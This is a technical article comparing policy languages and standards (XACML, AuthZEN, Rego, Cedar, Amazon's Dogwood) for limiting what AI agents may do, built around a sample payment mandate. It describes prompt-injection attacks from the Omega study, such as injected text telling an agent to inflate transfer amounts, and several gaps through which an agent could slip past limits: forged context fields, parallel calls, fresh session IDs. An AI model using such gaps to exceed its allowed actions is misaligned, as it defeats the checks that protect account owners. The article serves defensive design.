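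Where an obligation is attached can determine whether the engine returns it. An engine returns no obligations from rules it did not evaluate, and under permit-overrides it can stop at the first Permit. If two rules permit a transfer and only one carries the reporting obligation, the engine may omit that obligation, depending on which rule it evaluates first. The listing avoids this by attaching the obligation to the policy.

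### The other six clauses

XACML suits the waiver clause (6) well because different policy levels can use different precedence rules. An inner policy can hold the daily limit and the waiver under permit-overrides, so the waiver overrides the limit. An outer policy set can combine this policy with the freezing order and the approval rule under deny-overrides, so either the order or the rule can still block the payment.

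The approval clause (3) also fits XACML if another system supplies the approval record. The standard allows for high-value financial transactions that need more than one person's approval, and a request can describe several people in different capacities. A condition can then compare the payee, amount, time and approver. According to OASIS's *Two XACML Committee Specifications approved*, XACML now also has an add-on specification for separation of duties.

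XACML can express the daily limit (clause 2) and the provenance rule (clause 4) only in part, because its rules are stateless. They can test a running total or a label such as "verified", but another system has to maintain both and supply them with each request.

Clause 7 works for missing facts if the policy author sets every flag and nests the policies correctly. The payment system still has to deal with an unreachable decision point. A policy can use legitimate purpose (clause 8) only as an attribute that records someone else's judgment.

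### Why XACML lost ground

XACML had serious early users. OASIS's *XACML References, Version 1.28* lists talks from 2005 on integrating it into the Globus Toolkit, software for sharing computing resources between institutions. Credit Suisse seed-funded Securent, one of the first major implementations. Yet *Authorization* (2013), by a former Credit Suisse technologist, concluded that XACML had fallen short of expectations but was not dead.

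That post was part of a public quarrel. The analyst firm Forrester argued in *XACML is dead* (2013) that large enterprises had written their own authorization engines instead of adopting the standard. It added that XACML assumed a company with all its users in one central directory, while companies increasingly dealt with outside partners and services. Forrester drew on conversations with vendors and customers, which are fair evidence of disappointment but don't show how many companies used XACML. *Access Control*, from WSO2, a software company that implements the standard, gives more practical reasons for weak uptake: developers did not understand XACML well, its policies were complex to write and manage, performance could be inadequate, and checks written directly into an application were easier to build.

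*Anyone can kill off a protocol*, a reply by an analyst at the rival firm Gartner, objected that anyone who declares a standard dead has to offer an alternative. Forrester proposed OAuth, a protocol for giving applications limited access to accounts, which The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* (2013) described as inferior but easier to use. Gartner's objection was reasonable at the time, since OAuth could not replace a language of detailed rules. But the reply did not address the point about adoption, and newer policy languages have since provided alternatives.

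Attempts to simplify XACML have made slow progress. The vendor Axiomatics donated ALFA to OASIS in 2014 but acknowledges in *Is ALFA a part of the OASIS XACML Technical Committee Series* that ALFA did not become an OASIS standard. *ALFA 2.0* (Brossard, Clymer and Dimitrakos, 2024) proposed a revised version to the IETF, but the draft expired in January 2025. The IETF also declined a request in *Abbreviated Language For Authorization 2.0* (Brossard, 2025) for a session to explore the work.

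The OASIS committee is still active and published a draft successor to XACML, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, in February 2026. ACAL keeps XACML's model but no longer depends on XML, and XACML 4.0 becomes one of several ways to write it. The committee's minutes record three voting members when it sent the drafts to public review, a small base for a language that many vendors would have to adopt.

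### AuthZEN standardises the question and the answer

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, chose a narrower goal. Its AuthZEN working group standardised only the messages between enforcement point and decision point. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, place the policy language and the management of state outside the specification. For a 3,000-euro transfer, the gateway might send this question:

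```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "payments-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "transfer",
               "properties": {"amount": 3000, "currency": "EUR"}},
  "resource": {"type": "account", "id": "supplier-417"},
  "context":  {"time": "2026-12-01T10:15:00Z"}
}
```

An AuthZEN answer can be as short as `{"decision": false}`. The OpenID Foundation's members approved the API as a final specification in January 2026, with 81 votes for, one against and 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). Logius, a Dutch government agency for digital services, has already written a national version, the *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*.

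A successful AuthZEN evaluation returns only true or false, so an XACML engine behind this interface would have to convert NotApplicable and Indeterminate to false or report an error. This removes XACML's undefined cases and favours failing closed. But the gateway can no longer distinguish a prohibition from a missing fact unless the decision point gives the reason in an optional "context" field, whose format is chosen by each product's developers.

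Obligations go into the same free-form field. An enforcement point that does not understand the field's contents "MAY" reject the permission, whereas XACML requires it to refuse. A gateway could thus ignore the duty to report a transfer and still conform to AuthZEN. A draft add-on in the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* list of specifications would close this gap by requiring enforcement points to perform every attached obligation. It also defines some standard obligation types, which XACML 3.0 lacks, and a way for the two sides to establish in advance which types they both support. Babeanu (2026), in *Obligations and Advices*, had argued on the group's mailing list that there was nothing to negotiate, because an enforcement point must refuse whatever it cannot carry out. Refusal is enough for safety, but a company would probably rather learn in advance that its gateway cannot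 send reports than find out when the first urgent payment fails.

### The drafts for AI agents

AuthZEN's main work on agents concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a mapping called COAZ, for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN". When an agent calls a payment tool, for example, the gateway uses expressions in the tool's definition to copy the payee, the amount and the caller's identity into an AuthZEN question, which it sends to the decision point before the tool runs. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* explains that a denial comes back as a protocol error and the tool does not run. (Cerbos sells authorization software and employs Olivier.) The working group has since split COAZ into a general framework and an MCP part, and both are still drafts.

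Every rule depends on the quality of the mapping. If a tool's definition leaves out the amount, no policy language can enforce a spending limit from that question alone. Inconsistent names are another problem. Auto De Medeiros (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, objected that COAZ sets no common action names or resource types for MCP. Tulshibagwale (2026), in a message also titled *Updated COAZ proposal*, replied that the tool's name serves as the default action name. This always produces a valid question, but if one bank calls its tool "send_payment" and another calls its tool "wire_funds", a rule about "transfer" matches neither until someone writes a translation.

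*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft directly relevant to the approval clause, lets a decision point mark a denial as one that approval might change. For an unapproved 3,000-euro transfer, the gateway could submit an approval request, receive a reference number and wait. After the manager approves, the decision point evaluates the transfer again, so it can still deny the payment if a freezing order has arrived in the meantime. Olivier reports that human approval and agents acting on a user's behalf were the most discussed topics when the group presented its work in 2026.

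AuthZEN leaves the rule language open, so a company can replace its decision point without rebuilding its payment gateways. Vendors with competing languages can also support the same standard, which may help AuthZEN avoid some of XACML's adoption problems. The drawback is that rules are not portable, so a company that changes vendors may have to rewrite all eight clauses. Two conforming decision points can also hold different versions of the mandate, keep different running totals and return opposite answers to the same question.

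## Rego and Cedar, the policy languages in wide use

AuthZEN leaves the choice of rule language to each company, and Microsoft's control layer for agents accepts rules in Rego or Cedar. Both languages are used for policy-as-code, the practice of keeping an organisation's rules in files that a machine can evaluate, separate from the software they govern. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine that can check both server configurations and payments. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Cedar for the narrower task of deciding who may do what, and left out many features of a general language so that tools could prove facts about a set of rules.

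### How Rego decides

Rego descends from Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, which some research languages for agents also use. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes how Rego extends Datalog to nested data in JSON, a common text format for records. The request arrives as a document called *input*, and the company's tables, such as its supplier register, are in another called *data*. A rule has a name and a body. The engine searches for values that make every line of the body true. If it finds some, the rule takes its stated value, or *true* if none is stated. When several rules share a name, only one needs to succeed.

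The register rule (clause 1 of the payment mandate) and the missing-fact half of clause 7 could look like this:

```
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "transfer"
  input.payee.account in data.approved_accounts
  input.freezing_order == false
}
```

If the payee's account is not on the list, the rule body fails and *allow* keeps its default value, false. If the feed of court orders is offline and the request lacks the field *freezing_order*, the field is "undefined", and so is every comparison that uses it. The body then fails and the payment is blocked. Without the default line, *allow* would itself be undefined, and the payment gateway would have to be programmed to treat an empty answer as a refusal.

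Rules can also call built-in functions that read the clock, match text patterns or build messages. The built-in function *http.send* fetches data from another server during a decision. This is convenient for looking up a register, but the verdict then depends on a network connection and on data that may not have been logged.

Rego has no built-in precedence between permission and refusal. Suppose a second author adds the line `allow := false if input.freezing_order == true` to a file that already permits some transfers without checking for an order. When one of those transfers is subject to a freezing order, the old rule gives *true* and the new one gives *false*, and OPA returns an error because a single-valued rule cannot have two values. Authors usually avoid this by writing a separate *deny* rule and making *allow* require that no denial applies.

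### How Cedar decides

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids. Its scope says which principal (the person or program making the request), action and resource it covers, and optional conditions narrow it further. Facts about the request itself, such as the time, come in a record called *context*. The same two clauses would be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments-agent",
  action == Action::"transfer",
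  resource is Account
)
when { resource.registerStatus == "approved" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context has freezingOrder &&
         context.freezingOrder == false };
```

According to Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one permit policy evaluates to true and no forbid policy does, and it denies all other requests. Policy writers cannot change this rule. The order of the policies doesn't matter, and evaluation always ends because the language has no general loops or side effects.

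The fixed precedence suits a freezing order. To allow the finance officer's waiver (clause 6), the author has to add an *unless* clause to the policy that enforces the daily limit.

Cedar also has typed schemas. A schema lists the kinds of principal and resource, their attributes, and what a request for each action looks like:

```
entity Agent;
entity Account { registerStatus: String };
action transfer appliesTo {
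  principal: [Agent], resource: [Account],
  context: { amount: Long, freezingOrder?: Bool }
};
```

The question mark makes *freezingOrder* optional. A validator checks each policy against every combination of types that the schema allows. It rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing for it with *has*.

### A missing fact and a misspelt field

Both versions above require positive evidence that no freezing order exists. Many policy writers would more naturally write "refuse if there is an order", but in both languages that rule lets a payment through when the information about whether an order exists is missing.

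In Rego, the author would write `deny if input.freezing_order == true` and add the line `not deny` to the *allow* rule. If the field is missing, *deny* is undefined, and Rego evaluates `not deny` as true. In Cedar, the condition `when { context.freezingOrder == true }` causes an error if the attribute is missing. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. Ignoring a permit is safe because it can only remove a reason to allow the request, but ignoring a forbid removes the prohibition. XACML has the same weakness when an author forgets to mark an attribute as required. Cedar's engine reports which policies produced errors, so a gateway could refuse any payment whose decision came with one.

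A misspelled field name makes an occasional gap permanent. If the author of the *deny* rule types *freezing_ordr*, the field is undefined in every request and the rule never blocks anything. OPA accepts the file unless the company has set up a separate check against a schema. Cedar's validator would reject the same misspelling before the policy went live, but Cedar's documentation describes validation as optional, and the engine will run a policy that fails it. If a company skips the validator, the misspelled forbid policy produces an error on every request and blocks none of them.

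With the safer wording, the same misspelling in either language blocks every payment. This is a much better way to find the mistake, because someone will complain within the hour.

Even a validated policy depends on the request matching the schema. Suppose the schema requires every transfer to include the order's status, so the author leaves out the *has* test. If the host program then omits the status, the forbid policy can still produce an error and be left out of the decision.

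Rego's documentation describes two further mistakes that matter for payments. One can occur when a refusal rule builds its own error message. If the message includes the user's name and the name is missing, the function *sprintf* gives no result and the rule produces no refusal, even though the decision to refuse didn't depend on the name. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer way of inserting values, which prints "<undefined>" in place of the missing value.

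The other mistake is to confuse "some" with "every". A rule that looks for an approved payee in a batch of ten passes if it finds just one, so it could allow payments to nine unapproved payees. The keyword *every* fixes this, but a statement about every item in an empty list is true. A rule that "every required approver has signed" therefore passes if nobody has filled in the list of required approvers.

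### What Cedar gives up

The daily limit (clause 2) shows a difference in what the two languages can express. Given a list of recent payments, a Rego rule can add up those from the last 24 hours. Cedar can't loop over the list, so another program has to supply the total. The Cedar policy can then check that the total plus the new amount is at most 5,000 euros. All amounts have to be in cents because Cedar adds only integers. With either language, something outside the rules has to record the payments. Neither language is designed for rules about sequences of actions, which Dogwood is meant to handle.

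Rego can also return more than a yes or no. An OPA policy might return a record containing the verdict and a duty to report the transfer within five minutes, although the gateway must already be programmed to interpret that record. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", with diagnostics about the policies that led to the decision, so the reporting duty (clause 5) would need a separate mechanism.

Cutler and colleagues argue that expressive power is in tension with speed, safety and analysis. They accept Cedar's restrictions because these make the language analysable, meaning that a tool can prove facts about a rule set for all possible requests. A Rego rule can search lists of any length, negate what it finds and call functions on the result. For policies like these, no algorithm can always determine whether one permits everything that another permits. A tool may still answer that question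 for many particular policies, and people can test Rego policies on sample requests.

### Asking a solver about a rule change

Suppose the company has refused all payments to suppliers who joined the register in the last 30 days. This holds up too many small invoices, so it narrows the ban to payments above 1,000 euros. Let *r* mean that the payee is on the register, *n* that the payee is new, and *a* the amount in euros. The two rule sets permit a payment under these conditions:

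Old: *r* ∧ ¬*n*

New: *r* ∧ ¬(*n* ∧ *a* > 1000)

The question "does the new rule set permit anything the old one refused?" becomes the formula New ∧ ¬Old, which simplifies to

*r* ∧ *n* ∧ *a* ≤ 1000.

Cedar's tools build such formulas automatically and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Here the solver might return *r* = true, *n* = true and *a* = 800. The tool turns this into a sample request, an 800-euro payment to a new supplier, and the finance officer can decide whether to accept it. The reverse formula, Old ∧ ¬New, has no solution because *n* would have to be both false and true. The new rules therefore permit everything the old ones did.

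The answer is easy to see in a rule this short, but it can be surprising in a long one. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Someone adds a condition to the exclusion that the order must also exceed 200 items. This narrows the exclusion, even though the extra condition looks stricter, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The tool reports the discount action as "more permissive" and the untouched refund action as "equivalent".

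Cutler and colleagues describe the translation into formulas as sound, complete and decidable. This means that a result of "no difference" is a proof covering every request that fits the schema, any difference the solver reports is real, and the solver can always find an answer. They achieve this by using only kinds of logic that have a decision procedure. The translation states background facts, such as that no team may contain itself, for a finite set of cases, so the solver doesn't have to reason about all teams that might exist. In their example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

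For the mandate, a company could use this to check before each change that no transfer can pass while *freezingOrder* is true. The solver can't verify that the field is correct, though, because it has no access to the courts.

### Proofs about the design, tests of the code

An error in the engine could undo all of this, so Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They proved that a request is denied if any forbid policy is true for it or if no permit policy is. They also proved that the engine's shortcut for skipping irrelevant policies never skips a relevant one, and that a validated policy cannot cause most kinds of error on requests that fit the schema. The work, especially the proof about the validator, uncovered several bugs.

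Cedar's theorem about denial guarantees that a request is denied if any forbid policy evaluates to true. A forbid policy that refers to a missing attribute produces an error instead, so Cedar ignores it. A payment that the policy was meant to block can then go through if a permit policy allows it, without violating the theorem.

The proofs also cover only the Lean model, while companies run a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare the two by differential testing, feeding large numbers of random inputs to both and looking for any disagreement. This is strong evidence that the Rust code follows the model, but unlike the proofs, it cannot cover every input.

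### Speed

Cutler and colleagues also timed Cedar against Rego and OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships such as "editor of this list". On three example applications with random inputs, Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego and 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA. Cutler and colleagues built Cedar, and one of the applications was their own demonstration program. The tests used early 2024 software, so the results may not hold for current versions.

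Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), a university group, have since timed Rego on agent traffic. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, they measured 39.8 milliseconds per policy check, against about 1.67 seconds per request to the language model. They did not test Cedar, and their figure may include some handling of messages around the engine, so it does not show which language is faster. It suggests that speed is a poor reason to choose between them for an agent that pays invoices, though it might reasonably matter more for a web service that makes thousands of decisions a second.

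### Cedar in Amazon's agent gateway

Amazon's AgentCore Gateway sits between agents and their tools. Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no Cedar policy permits. AWS says it chose Cedar for its readability, its predictable evaluation and, above all, its analysis tools. The choice is unsurprising because AWS created Cedar, but AgentCore does put the analysis to practical use.

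When an administrator attaches policies, the service analyses the whole set and rejects the change if it finds a likely mistake. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". In another example, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but a second forbids all their refunds below $500, so the first has no effect. AWS also runs these checks on policies that a language model has drafted from prose.

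The gateway can evaluate policies before the agent supplies a call's arguments. If no arguments would make a call to a tool permissible, the gateway leaves that tool off the list it gives the agent. This keeps the model from wasting steps on calls the gateway would refuse anyway.

AWS separates facts by source, and any payment rule needs to do the same. In its discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A policy can cap the quantity but can't check whether the customer asked for it. In the mandate, the gateway itself must look up the register and the freezing order. If the agent could fill in the field *freezingOrder*, it could write "false", and both versions of the rule would be useless.

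### Omega: a small language that compiles into Rego

Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues, runs agents on cloud machines with hardware-protected memory. Its users write rules in a small language made for agents, which a compiler translates into Rego. One term in the language, *numCalls*, counts how often the agent has called a tool, and another, *userAllows*, prompts the user for permission. OPA evaluates the compiled rules outside the agent, so the developers did not have to write a new engine.

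Bodea and colleagues tested the policies by putting malicious text in the agent's context to make the agent misuse its tools. One attack used the claim that people must always buy guitars in pairs, and the matching policy limited the agent to one purchase. The five kinds of attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without policies and in none with them. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies to match, and the tools were mock-ups. The result shows that a suitable rule can stop an attack, but a company would still have to think of the rule beforehand.

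In one attack, the user asked the agent to send 125 dollars, and the attacker told it to add 1,000 to the amount of any transfer. Omega's policy requires the user to confirm each transfer, so the defence works only if the user notices the wrong amount.

The models also did not always complete the task correctly when an attack was blocked. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions and for 71.2% with the malicious text present. Policies raised this to 81%, because the model could try something else after a refusal. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, recovered only from 18.3% to 27.3%.

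### A proposal to carry Rego in OAuth requests

OPA usually enforces rules within one organisation, but an agent that shops or pays on someone's behalf deals with several. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such an agent should carry its rules with it. Three of the five authors work for Alibaba, one for Cisco and one for Okta, which sells login services. They published the proposal in June 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. The IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless they renew it.

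Under the proposal, the agent asks an OAuth authorization server for access and proposes a Rego policy to limit its own behaviour, for example by capping each purchase at $50. It adds a plain list of the actions and web addresses it wants to use. The server checks the policy's syntax, rejects dangerous functions such as *http.send*, and compares the list with what the agent may do. If it approves, it issues an access token with the policy attached. The shop or bank then runs the policy on every call. It must refuse the call if the result is false or undefined, or if the policy engine is unreachable, so the draft requires systems to fail closed more consistently than AuthZEN or XACML does.

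Its main difficulty is that the agent proposes the rules that will bind it. Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks strict but contains a loophole. Ideally the server would check that the policy permits no more than it should, but they note that this check is undecidable for Rego in general. They let the server use the plain list as an approximation, but that list has no amounts, so a policy with a cap of 50,000 euros could pass the same check as one with a cap of 5,000. The server may also run a light analysis or ask the account's owner to consent, but the owner is unlikely to spot a subtle loophole in a page of Rego.

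Cedar would make the comparison decidable, and an earlier draft, *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Cecchetti, 2024), proposed putting Cedar policies into the same kind of request. Its example permits one payment of exactly 123.50 euros to a named merchant and account, and the server may return a narrower policy than the agent requested. Cecchetti, who worked at Amazon, had not yet written the security section when that version expired in August 2024.

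Neither language supplies a shared vocabulary of agreed names and meanings for the fields that rules refer to. Liu and colleagues leave the structure of *input* to a "bilateral agreement" between the agent's side and the service, much as XACML does with obligations. If a policy tests *amount* and the bank calls the field *value*, the comparison is undefined and the bank refuses every payment.

The same five authors published a companion draft in July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It makes Rego policies the main way to authorize an agent and treats OAuth's older "scopes", which are fixed lists of permissions, as optional. When a request has both, the draft gives the policy precedence but also describes the scope as an outer boundary. If the policy permits a transfer and the scope does not, the first rule allows the transfer and the second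 forbids it.

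## Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions

Rego and Cedar rely on another program to record what an agent has done. In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. It adds one kind of condition to Cedar, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* presents it as a language built for AI agents. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway already enforces Dogwood policies.

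Amazon kept Dogwood separate because Cedar would lose one of its main advantages if its decisions depended on earlier actions. Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, and auditing and automated analysis both depend on this, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains. Under a daily limit, a 2,000-euro transfer may be allowed at nine o'clock and forbidden at noon because of transfers made in between. Cedar's analysis tools do not support this kind of condition. A company whose rules only concern single requests can stay with Cedar and keep the proofs those tools provide.

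### The logic underneath

Dogwood's new conditions come from metric first-order temporal logic, which Hublet and colleagues also used for their monitor that closes doors. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) describes the logic as a way to specify rules about streams of events, each with data and a time stamp. "Temporal" means a formula can refer to earlier or later moments, and "metric" means it can measure the time between them. "First-order" means it can use variables for things such as users and amounts.

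A published example is a fraud rule that limits each user's withdrawals over 31 days to 10,000. In slightly simplified notation:

□ ∀*u*, *s*. [*s* = SUM of *a* over ◆₃₁ (withdraw(*u*, *a*) ∧ tp(*i*))] → *s* ≤ 10,000

In words, the formula means "Always, for every user *u* and every number *s*, if *s* is the sum of the amounts *a* that *u* withdrew at any point *i* in the past 31 days, then *s* is at most 10,000." The box means "always", and the diamond means "at some point in the past 31 days". The term tp(*i*) records the position of each withdrawal in the log. Without it, the formula would add each distinct amount only once, so two withdrawals of 3,000 would count as one.

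Researchers have built tools for this logic for more than a decade. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, recounts the history of one of them, MonPoly, which can check formulas against live events or a stored log. A company could therefore test a new rule on last year's payments before using it to block new ones. For a similar purpose, Amazon's service has a "log only" mode that shows what a rule would decide without enforcing it.

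### Events and operators

According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each tool call. A *request* event records an authorized call and its arguments. If the tool succeeds, a *response* event adds the results. An *error* event means a policy denied the call or the tool failed. Dogwood rules can search these events in four main ways.

| Operator | What it tests | Example |
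|---|---|---|
| *formerly within* | A matching event occurred in the window | The agent looked up this account in the past hour |
| *since within* | A condition has held ever since a matching event | No transfer has completed since the last approval |
| *count* | The number of matching events | More than three transfers in five minutes |
| *sum* | The total of a field over matching events | Transfers in 24 hours exceed 5,000 euros |

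The rule in the account example stops a model from paying an account number it made up. It could also cover part of clause 4 of the mandate if the lookup tool reads only verified records, because a number from a forged invoice would then not match any earlier result.

Before each decision, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition and stores the result in a field of Cedar's *context* record. Cedar then decides as usual.

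### Two clauses and an event log

With shortened names and amounts in whole euros, the daily limit (clause 2) and the approval rule (clause 3) would look roughly like this:

```
// Clause 2: at most 5,000 euros in any 24 hours
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (i: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (Action::"transfer"::request{
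        eventResource: resource, input.amount: a } && tp(i)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};

// Clause 3: small transfers need no approval
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 2500 };

// Clause 3: larger ones need a matching approval
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approvePayment"::response{
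    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee: context.input.payee,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true,
    output.independent: true }
};

permit (principal, action == Action::"approvePayment", resource);
```

The last line lets the agent ask for approval. Without it, the gateway would deny the call to the approval tool, so the response event that the rule checks for would never occur.

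The field *independent* is there for the separation of duties. The approval tool has to set it after checking that the approver is not the requester. The rule cannot check this from the event's principal, because the agent made the call to the approval tool and its name is therefore on the event. A rule that requires two different managers would be harder still. AWS warns that *count* counts events and not people, so one manager approving twice would satisfy it. (InfoQ also lists an operator for counting distinct values, which the service's documentation leaves out of its list.)

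Suppose the agent makes these calls in one session:

| Time | Call | 24-hour total with this call | Approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Transfer 2,000 to A | 2,000 | Not needed | Allow |
| Mon 10:00 | Transfer 2,800 to B | 4,800 | None | Deny |
| Mon 10:05 | Ask approval for 2,800 to B | – | Manager approves | Allow |
| Mon 10:08 | Transfer 2,850 to B | 4,850 | None for this amount | Deny |
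| Mon 10:10 | Transfer 2,800 to B | 4,800 | Five minutes old | Allow |
| Mon 11:30 | Transfer 500 to C | 5,300 | Not needed | Deny |
| Tue 09:01 | Transfer 500 to C | 3,300 | Not needed | Allow |

The denied transfers leave only error events, so they do not count toward later totals. By Tuesday at 09:01 the first transfer is more than 24 hours old, so the total no longer includes it. The total always includes the call under review, so a rule that adds that call's amount again would count it twice.

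### Three transfers at once

The daily limit above sums requests. A rule's author might prefer to sum responses, since only completed transfers move money, but then an agent can exceed the limit by making several tool calls in parallel, as agents often do. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which three 2,000-dollar transfers arrive together under a 5,000-dollar cap. A rule that sums responses would allow all three, because the bank has not yet completed any of them.

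| Transfer | Sum of completed transfers | Verdict | Sum of requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Allow | 2,000 | Allow |
| Second | 0 | Allow | 4,000 | Allow |
| Third | 0 | Allow | 6,000 | Deny |

The rule that sums completed transfers allows 6,000 dollars to leave the account, while the rule that sums requests allows only 4,000. The two rules differ by one word in Dogwood, *response* or *request*. Adding the current amount to the completed total would fix the first rule for transfers made one after another, but in this example each check would still count only 2,000 dollars. An author who tests the rule one payment at a time would not notice the fault.

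Summing requests can block a retry when a counted transfer later fails. If the bank rejects the first transfer in the example, only 2,000 dollars have moved, but the rule still counts 4,000. It will deny a 2,000-dollar retry until an earlier request drops out of the window, which under the mandate could take a day.

A payment limit should probably keep counting failed requests and leave the exceptions to a person. AgentCore also records an error event when a policy denies a call, so if a rule subtracted the transfers that ended in an error event, an agent could propose a 6,000-dollar transfer, be refused, and gain 6,000 dollars of extra room. Each event carries an identifier for its request, which could connect a failure to the transfer that caused it, but AWS leaves this identifier out of its list of fields that a rule may use. An error may also mean only that the bank's reply got lost after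 the money had gone. Amazon's own payment service similarly deducts from a session's budget before it signs a payment, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

Approvals need the opposite choice, because a request for approval doesn't show that anyone approved. The rule must therefore check for a response, and the agent must wait until the gateway has recorded one.

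AWS's example of a single-use approval has the same weakness as the sum of completed transfers. It permits a transfer if no transfer has *completed* since the last approval, so two transfers sent together could both use the same approval. The mandate's daily limit happens to prevent this, because any two transfers above 2,500 euros together exceed it. But once the finance officer waives that limit (clause 6), one approval could cover two identical payments. One remedy is to count matching requests and approvals over the past hour and refuse the transfer if requests outnumber approvals. This would sometimes refuse a properly approved payment, because an earlier approval drops out of the count before the request that used it.

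### What the event log must guarantee

A Dogwood rule depends on a correct history, while a stateless rule depends only on correct facts about one request. If the log loses a 2,000-euro transfer, the agent can exceed the daily limit by 2,000 euros. If the log loses an approval, the agent only has to ask again. Missing events make limits looser and prerequisites stricter, so clause 2 fails open and clause 3 fails closed.

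The list of requirements in Dogwood's code repository, as InfoQ reports it, is long:

- Trusted timestamps. A clock that runs fast would drop old payments from the total too early.
- Authenticated events, since anyone who can forge an approval event can open the way for a large transfer.
- Consistent names for actions and fields. If the bank renames its tool from "transfer" to "send_payment", the totals no longer include earlier payments.
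- Durable storage, logged decisions and strict separation between customers' histories.
- A policy on how long to keep the records, which can contain sensitive data.

Amazon runs the log for companies that use AgentCore. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), agents cannot see the rules or touch the stored history. Other companies would have to build their own log. The interpreter Amazon published in August is for exploring and testing the language, not for production. AWS has since introduced a separate Dogwood Local Engine.

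### Limits of Amazon's service

AgentCore keeps history separately for each session, a group of calls with the same session ID. The program that calls the gateway chooses this ID. If it opens a new session for every invoice, each total starts at zero and the agent never reaches the daily limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* states that the limits apply within a session, not across all of a caller's sessions. The rule in the listing therefore does not enforce clause 2 by itself. The company must also ensure that all payments use one session ID, which the agent must not be able to change. Calls with no session ID are less of a problem, because the gateway rejects them when any temporal policy is in place.

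Rule changes create another gap. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions because their history no longer matches the new rules, and the agent has to start again with an empty history. If the company lowers the daily limit from 5,000 to 3,000 euros at noon, after the agent has paid 4,000, the agent can pay another 3,000 in its new session. That makes 7,000 euros in one day, more than either version of the rule allows. Even a change to an unrelated temporal policy on the same engine resets the total.

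A company could avoid both gaps by keeping the total in its own payment ledger and passing it to an ordinary Cedar rule. The ledger would have to include transfers still in progress, or the problem of simultaneous payments would return.

Time windows can be at most 24 hours long, which is just enough for the mandate's daily limit but not for the 31-day fraud rule. Each policy can have at most three temporal operators, though an author can often split a long procedure into several policies. In one of AWS's examples, one policy requires the agent to check the balance before reading the transaction history, and another requires it to read the history before making a transfer. Each engine can have at most 25 temporal policies. The service also can't track a session across AWS accounts or regions, so a company with gateways in Frankfurt and Dublin could not use it to enforce a shared limit.

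### What the rules lose in analysis

Cedar's tools for comparing rule sets, now open source according to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, can compare two versions with different limits on single transfers. They cannot compare the versions if the company shortens the window in clause 2 from 24 hours to 12, because the result depends on which histories are possible. For this one rule, it is obvious that the shorter window makes the limit looser, but the effect of a change is much less obvious when it involves several rules at once. InfoQ also reports that evaluation can take longer as the event log grows.

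Cedar's fixed precedence partly solves this problem, because no permit can override a forbid. Suppose the company keeps the freezing-order rule as an ordinary Cedar forbid policy and proves that it covers every transfer made while an order is in force. That proof still holds after the company adds Dogwood rules. The company can therefore write its absolute prohibitions in Cedar and analyse them separately, though it gets no such proof for the daily limit.

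Demand for both features extends beyond Amazon. Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (November 2026) explains why OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, is adopting Cedar. The reasons include decidable comparison of policies and "a path to temporal policies". So far, Dogwood offers temporal policies only by giving up decidable comparison.

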